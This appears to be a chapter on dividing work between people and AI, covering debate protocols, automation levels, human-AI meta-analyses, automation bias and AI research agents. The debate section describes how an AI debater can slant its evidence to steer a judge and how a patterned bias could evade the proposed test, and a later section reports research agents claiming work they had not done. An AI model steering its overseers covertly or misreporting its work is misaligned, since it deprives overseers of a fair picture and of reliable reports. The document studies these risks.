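| 4. Goal-generating | Research agendas, policy goals | Authority to set and revise the goal, with AI as adviser |
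| 5. Requiring an accountable person | Medical sign-off, judicial decisions | Final decision by somebody with the evidence, time and power to refuse |

A single project can belong to several tiers. A compiler can check all of a coding agent's output for formal errors, while sampled tests give partial evidence that the program works. A long run also needs checkpoints, and a dispute about what the program is for has to go to the people with authority to settle it. The grades are qualitative judgements, so two organisations could place the same task in different tiers. They are mainly useful for stopping people from treating success in one tier as a substitute for a check in another, such as assuming that a program does what it should because it compiles.

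### Mathematics with a person in the loop

Mathematicians have divided work with machines in this way since the 1960s. *Semi-Automated Mathematics* (1969) describes a series of programs written by James Guard and colleagues in Princeton. The user set a problem, watched the formulas that the program derived, and intervened to guide the search. Guard's group used the fifth version, SAM V, to study lattices, a kind of algebraic structure. The program derived an intermediate formula, now called SAM's lemma, which the group recognised as the key to an open question.

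A user of a proof assistant divides a theorem into smaller claims and may hand one of them to an automated prover. If the prover succeeds, other software reconstructs its proof for the proof assistant's kernel to check. If the prover fails, the user supplies another intermediate claim or tries a different approach, depending on where the prover got stuck. Unlike someone supervising a self-driving car, the user can take as long as necessary, and a bad suggestion only wastes time.

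The Equational Theories Project used this arrangement on a large scale. Terence Tao launched it online in September 2024 to study magmas, which are sets with an operation ∘ that combines any two elements into one. The operation need not obey familiar rules such as the commutative law, x ∘ y = y ∘ x. The participants took the 4,694 simplest equational laws, those that use the operation at most four times, and asked for every ordered pair of different laws whether the first implies the second. There are 22,028,942 such pairs.

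A small table can refute an implication. Let the elements be 0 and 1, and let x ∘ y be 0 if both are 1, and 1 otherwise. This operation is commutative, but it is not associative, because (0 ∘ 0) ∘ 1 is 0 and 0 ∘ (0 ∘ 1) is 1. The commutative law therefore does not imply the associative law. Programs tried every table on up to four elements, including about 4.3 billion (4¹⁶) on four elements, and refuted most of the false implications. Automated provers, especially one called Vampire, found many of the remaining proofs and counterexamples.

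People chose the question, organised the work and wrote general theorems that settled many cases at once. They were also needed for the hardest cases. Some implications hold in every finite magma but fail in an infinite one, so no search through finite tables can refute them. The volunteers invented ways to build suitable infinite tables, for example by filling in one entry at a time under rules that prevent a later conflict. Lean checked the results, so participants could use strangers' proofs without judging the competence of the people who wrote them.

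*The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collaboration settled all 22 million questions. About 37 per cent of the implications are true. Only about 10,700 of the true ones needed direct proofs, and about 587,000 of the false ones needed direct refutations, because the others followed by combining results. For example, if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. The participants had answers to nearly all the questions within weeks but did not complete the formal verification until April 2025.

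No program can decide for every pair of equational laws whether one implies the other. As with the five-state Busy Beaver machines, the participants avoided this limit by settling a finite list, in this case of 22 million questions. The project was unusually well suited to machines because a program could generate all the laws, which left little danger of mistranslating an informal question. Large language models contributed much less in 2024 than conventional provers did. Since AI systems can now find and formalise research-level proofs, a similar project might need people for fewer of its hard cases, but people would still have to decide whether the questions were worth asking.

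### Debate before a limited judge

A kernel can check only formal proofs. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed another way to divide the work for questions that nobody can formalise. Two AI systems defend opposite answers, and a judge who knows much less than either decides which has argued better. The three researchers hoped that a false claim is harder to defend than to attack, which would make honesty the best strategy.

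The theoretical case for debate comes from the study of how much computation problems require. For example, an adviser might claim that White can force a win in a board game that lasts 40 moves, with two possible moves at each turn. To prove this alone, the adviser would have to show the judge a strategy that answers all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible sequences of Black's 20 moves. In a debate, one system plays White and another plays Black. If the claim is true, White can win whatever Black does, so the judge only has to look at one finished game.

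Irving and colleagues proved a general version, in which the judge's working time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. With one adviser, this judge can check answers to problems in the class NP. With two debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with similarly limited memory but possibly far more time. Most experts believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. Debate can therefore make some questions that take a great deal of computation quick to judge, but it does not overcome Turing's limits, because PSPACE contains no undecidable problems.

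Perfect play is a large assumption, because it may require an impractical amount of computation. In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a version of debate in which an honest debater needs only a modest amount of computation. Holland, Zhu and Xue study one of its protocols in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026). Two systems debate the likely result of a long computation, some steps of which may call for human judgement. System A claims that the computation outputs "yes" with probability at least two thirds, and system B disputes this.

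1. For each step, A states the probability that the next symbol is 1.
2. A and B each contribute to a random number that neither can control. This number determines the symbol, using the probability that A stated.
3. B either lets the debate continue or objects that A's probability is wrong.
4. If B objects, the judge tests only that step, by sampling it repeatedly. A loses if its figure is too far from the result, and wins otherwise.
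5. If B never objects, the final symbol is the verdict.

The judge thus examines at most one step of a computation that may have millions. But A's figures need only be close to the truth, and Holland and colleagues show that A can use this leeway to promote a claim it was not asked to prove. In their example, two systems debate whether a bridge is unsafe. A can win honestly while choosing and slanting its evidence to suggest that neglected maintenance caused the damage.

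In the formal version, A raises or lowers all its probabilities by a small amount Δ, depending on a hidden fact. If Δ is below a certain limit, the bias hardly affects A's chance of winning, but the record still reveals information about the hidden fact. That information grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where T is the number of steps, until there is nothing left to reveal. This assumes that every step has a probability between 0.01 and 0.99. For a computation that is not very sensitive to small errors, the limit on Δ can be 1/2,400. At that limit, Δ²T reaches 1 only after nearly six million steps. This is a rough indication, because the theorem leaves a constant unspecified, but it suggests that a bias with little effect on the verdict reveals much only in a long debate.

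Holland and colleagues propose letting B object to a persistent bias as well as to a single bad figure. The judge would then average A's errors over the last W steps. Because random errors tend to cancel, this test can detect a bias √W times smaller, so a window of 10,000 steps makes it 100 times more sensitive. An honest A still wins with probability at least 3/5 when its claim is true, while an A with a constant bias above the new threshold wins with probability at most 1/150. The test requires more work from the judge and is designed for a constant bias. If A raised some figures and lowered others in a pattern known to the reader, the average error would stay near zero and the information would still reach the reader.

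The complexity theorem still holds, but this result shows that a judge can reach a correct verdict without getting a fair picture. This matters most when the judge will use the same record for a later decision. Telling the judge something true about maintenance may even help. The danger is that A decides what the judge learns, for reasons nobody has examined.

### Levels and stages of automation

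In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely controlled undersea vehicles, published a ten-level scale for dividing a single decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person works without the computer. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, a short list or a single recommendation. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects within a limited time. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the person. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only when asked at level 8, and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it leaves the person out altogether.

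A route planner that offers three routes is at level 3. One that offers a single route is at level 4, and one that also drives the car along that route once the driver approves is at level 5. Chiodo and colleagues would call the last two trivial monitoring, since the driver can only accept or refuse. Involved interaction doesn't fit naturally at any single level, because the person contributes to a series of decisions, each of which may be at a different level.

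In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree.

| Arrangement | Acquiring information | Analysing it | Selecting a decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
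| Planner with several routes | Machine | Machine | Driver | Driver |
| Uber test car | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine, unless the employee took over |
| Equational Theories Project | Programs list the laws | Provers and people find proofs | Lean accepts or rejects each proof | Programs combine the accepted results |
| Debate | AI systems | AI systems | Judge | Whoever acts on the verdict |

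Parasuraman and colleagues were willing to automate the first two stages heavily if the machine was reliable. They were more cautious about automating decisions where mistakes are dangerous, because a person who no longer makes the decisions may lose the skill and awareness needed to take over. The mathematics project is a reasonable exception because its decisions are about whether a text is a proof, and a kernel makes those more reliably than a person can.

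None of the four stages includes choosing the system's purpose. Rahwan (2017) observes in *Society-in-the-Loop* that a human operator usually serves a goal that everyone already shares, such as landing an aeroplane safely. A program that controls millions of cars may have to trade passengers' safety against pedestrians' safety. Operators who each watch one car cannot settle that trade-off for everyone on the road, however often the software queries them. Rahwan wants the public to settle it through institutions like those that hold a government to account, and to monitor whether the programs comply.

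## Whether adding a person improves the result

A person and a machine working together may do worse than the machine alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 451 experiments in which people worked with generative AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone. But in the 54 experiments that also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone.

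The same three researchers had found this pattern in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To be included, an experiment had to report how well people and the AI each did alone and how well they did together. Most of the experiments used older kinds of AI.

Both analyses express differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. If scores follow a bell curve, a g of 0.53 means an average person with AI would outperform about 70 per cent of people working alone. The table gives 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

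| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 106 | 451 (54 also tested the AI alone) |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 (171 for the AI comparison) |
| Together, against people alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Together, against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two sets of experiments hardly overlap, so the newer analysis is close to a replication, though by the same team. AI agents did most of the work, with OpenAI models screening 15,495 records, reading the papers that passed and extracting the numbers. The three researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an Anthropic model checked 30 more. Its screening decisions matched those of the OpenAI models in 90 per cent of cases, and it found no wrong figures in its sample, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that models from different companies may make similar errors.

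Comparing a team with the better of its two members is also slightly unfair to the team. When a person and an AI system are about equally good, which one scores higher in a given experiment depends on chance, so using the higher score as the benchmark sets it slightly too high. An organisation has to choose between the person and the AI before it knows their scores. This bias is too small to explain the largest losses, which occurred where the AI was better than people.

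### When a second opinion helps

One group of experiments in the 2024 analysis used the same design and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time and people 55 per cent. Together they were right 69 per cent of the time, which was better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. When identifying birds from photographs, the AI was again right 73 per cent of the time, but people were right 81 per cent of the time, and together they reached 90 per cent.

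The wider results were similar. The combination did better than either the person or the AI alone when people were the better of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

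Some arithmetic shows why this judgement becomes harder as machines improve. Let a be the machine's accuracy, r the chance that a person corrects a wrong answer, and s the chance that the person spoils a right one. The accuracy of the two together is

a + (1 − a)r − as,

so adding the person helps only if (1 − a)r is greater than as. Suppose a reviewer corrects 40 per cent of the machine's errors and spoils 5 per cent of its correct answers. If the machine gets 700 of 1,000 cases right, the reviewer repairs 120 and spoils 35. If the machine gets 980 right, the same reviewer repairs 8 and spoils 49. To be worth having, a reviewer of the better machine must almost never overrule it wrongly.

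The kind of task mattered too. In the 2024 meta-analysis, combining people with AI worsened results on decisions, where people chose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27), but seemed to improve them on creative tasks, such as writing a text or making an image (g = 0.19). The creative gain was based on only 34 effect sizes and could have been due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. A person writing with AI can leave the routine passages to it, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each did the whole task.

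This suggests giving people and AI separate parts of the work, as Licklider had proposed. Only three of the 106 earlier experiments did so, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 analysis, experiments with some division of labour had better results on both comparisons. But those experiments may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues did not correct for the number of factors they tested. They also found larger gains over people alone when the AI explained its answers, whereas explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis.

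Results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use. In medicine, for example, *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. The model did well on its own, so the doctors did not make full use of its advice.

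### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of these experiments test people who are still in practice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) considers what happens to operators after years of supervising a machine, mainly in chemical plants and other industrial processes, with some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable automate everything they can, which leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. These tend to be the hardest cases, and automation has removed the routine work through which operators learned to handle them.

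Bainbridge described several reasons it is hard to take over from a machine. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, but someone out of practice overshoots and has to correct repeatedly. The operator also needs to know the current state of the plant. Operators who controlled plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. In an emergency there is no time for this. Something has probably already gone wrong when the operator takes over, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

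Watching for faults is no easier. Earlier experiments had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic alarm can detect faults instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. If the computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person cannot check its decisions as it makes them. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor of such a computer "has been given an impossible task".

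The 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 in Indonesia is a possible example. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots failed to monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disengaged, they could not recover control. Htin, a lawyer, attributes their inattention to the system's past reliability. The sequence matches the one Bainbridge described, but one accident cannot establish how often it happens.

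She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. Because nobody can simulate an unknown fault, training should teach general strategies rather than set responses. If a process can fail within seconds, the response must be automatic. If a reliable automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. She thought that the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, since their operators would get the least practice.

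Bainbridge's argument draws on earlier studies, and she did not measure how much skill operators lose. Her argument applies most strongly where somebody must take over at short notice. A mathematician can spend a month reading an AI system's proof, but may still become worse at finding errors after years of not writing proofs. The meta-analyses provide little evidence about this because their estimates do not cover long-term effects on learning or skill. A tool that improves a doctor's results in an experiment could still leave the doctor less able to catch its mistakes ten years later.

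### How often people accept a wrong answer

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, can lead people to follow its wrong advice or overlook a problem it fails to flag, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains. Most experiments measure only how often people follow wrong advice.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent. Among very experienced radiologists it fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The experimenters had invented the AI product and chosen its errors, so these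 figures show how people respond to supposed AI advice, but do not predict how many mistakes a real system would cause in a hospital.

A study of pathologists, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found much smaller effects. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold. They corrected an error in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgement in 38 (about 7 per cent of all assessments), a net loss of nine correct judgements. Time pressure did not change how often they abandoned correct judgements, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

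People also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with cadets at the West Point military academy. The analysis used only easy rounds, in which participants could check the answer by looking. The public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Warning people to be sceptical could therefore make results worse, especially with an accurate machine, because they may reject several right answers for each additional wrong one they catch.

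Some of the variation may come from the design of the experiments. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine paid online workers to do unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The other four all tested experts on their own kind of work. Workers paid by the task have little reason to check advice carefully, but professionals may also lack the time to do so if they are overworked. The evidence suggests that employers and designers can make automation bias more or less common, although Chiodo and colleagues class it as a failure of the person.

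### Chess over the long run

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's computer Deep Blue, the world chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which each could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov thought the computers had cancelled out his advantage in calculation.

"Freestyle" tournaments later let people and programs enter in any combination. In 2005 two American amateurs using three ordinary computers won one of these, ahead of grandmasters who also used computers. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay that teams of people and machines had dominated even the strongest computers. He credited the amateurs' victory to their skill in directing their programs, for example by having them examine particular positions more deeply. Teams still seemed to do well in 2014, when they reportedly had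 53 wins in a freestyle event and programs playing alone had 42.

The advantage then faded, probably during the later 2010s. Programs became so strong that a person who overruled one was much more likely to introduce a mistake than to correct one. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use programs, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws. A skilled player can still choose an opening or decide which lines a program should examine, but this rarely wins a game against an opponent with a similar program.

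The evidence for this well-known history is limited because the tournaments were not controlled experiments. Teams used different programs and hardware, so a team might have won because it had better equipment, and win counts mean little without the number of games each side played. Nobody established exactly when the human contribution stopped mattering. The general pattern is better supported because it agrees with the meta-analyses. People helped while they could still recognise positions that programs misjudged, and they lost that ability as the programs improved.

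Chess has fixed rules and an agreed aim, so it may be a poor guide to work where people have to decide what counts as success. It is a better guide to checking whether a machine's answer is right. Even if a human reviewer improves an AI system's results now, reviewing the next version's results may make them worse.

### Open-ended research

Researchers must decide what is worth trying and when to give up. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports two case studies testing whether AI agents can do this. In each, the researchers gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of an unpublished paper submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when tables of data have changed in ways that could mislead a model. Each agent had six days,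 $3,000 of model use and further money for computing. The original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The researchers intervened only to fix a bug in the agents' software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Even so, the original authors rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

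The agents began with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the original authors. But they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial data sets, and gave up the most ambitious ideas within ten hours. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents did not recognise which ones were serious enough to abandon the approach. They narrowed their claims and added caveats, even though they had enough time and money left to start again.

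Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. When they repeated one of the studies with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, most of the failures recurred. Companies have released stronger models since.

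In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested some of these newer models on a larger scale. Scientists, most of them from American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each follow-up must meet to succeed. Nine agents each attempted all 15, and none of the 135 resulting papers met every condition. An integrity check failed 114 of the papers, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers passing this check.

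The test was strict, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition. GPT-6 Astra also graded all the papers, including its own, so the scores depend partly on that model's judgement. Kirgis and colleagues had found no significant attempt to misrepresent results in the final papers they examined. The difference may be due to the tasks, the models, or Lee and colleagues' broader check, which also covered mismatches between a paper and its code.

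Both studies identified work that the agents did badly alone, but neither tested the same agents with a human partner, so they do not measure how much a person's help would have improved that work. People also supplied the research questions in both studies, so the results are evidence about designing experiments and judging what is worth publishing, but provide little evidence about choosing a field's next question.

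According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure is self-reported and covers OpenAI's own research staff over about six months to July 2026. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the figure excludes those with unclear results.

The figure shows that a substantial minority of the tasks succeeded without any intervention. It doesn't show that more than half would have failed without help, because a researcher might have intervened to correct an error, to supply a missing fact or because they had changed their mind about what they wanted. OpenAI also says that its staff still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning accounts for a very small share of what its agents write. These statements describe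 what researchers choose to delegate, which may differ from what the agents could do.

### Where a machine may not decide alone

All these studies measure performance, such as how often people catch errors or whether experts would accept a paper. They do not measure anyone's authority to set a system's goals, which does not depend on how well that person performs. Bainbridge expected people to keep a large role in automated systems partly because the public would not accept dangerous systems without human involvement, however efficient the machines became.

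Where law or ethics requires a person to decide, the practical question is how much the AI helps that person. Vaccaro and colleagues say that comparing the person and AI together with people alone is useful in such cases, and by that measure AI usually helps. Comparing the combination with the AI alone shows how much performance is lost by requiring a person to decide. In the hotel-review experiment, leaving the final decision to people lowered accuracy by four percentage points. That would be a large loss for sorting reviews, but a patient might reasonably accept a similar one to keep the right to refuse treatment.
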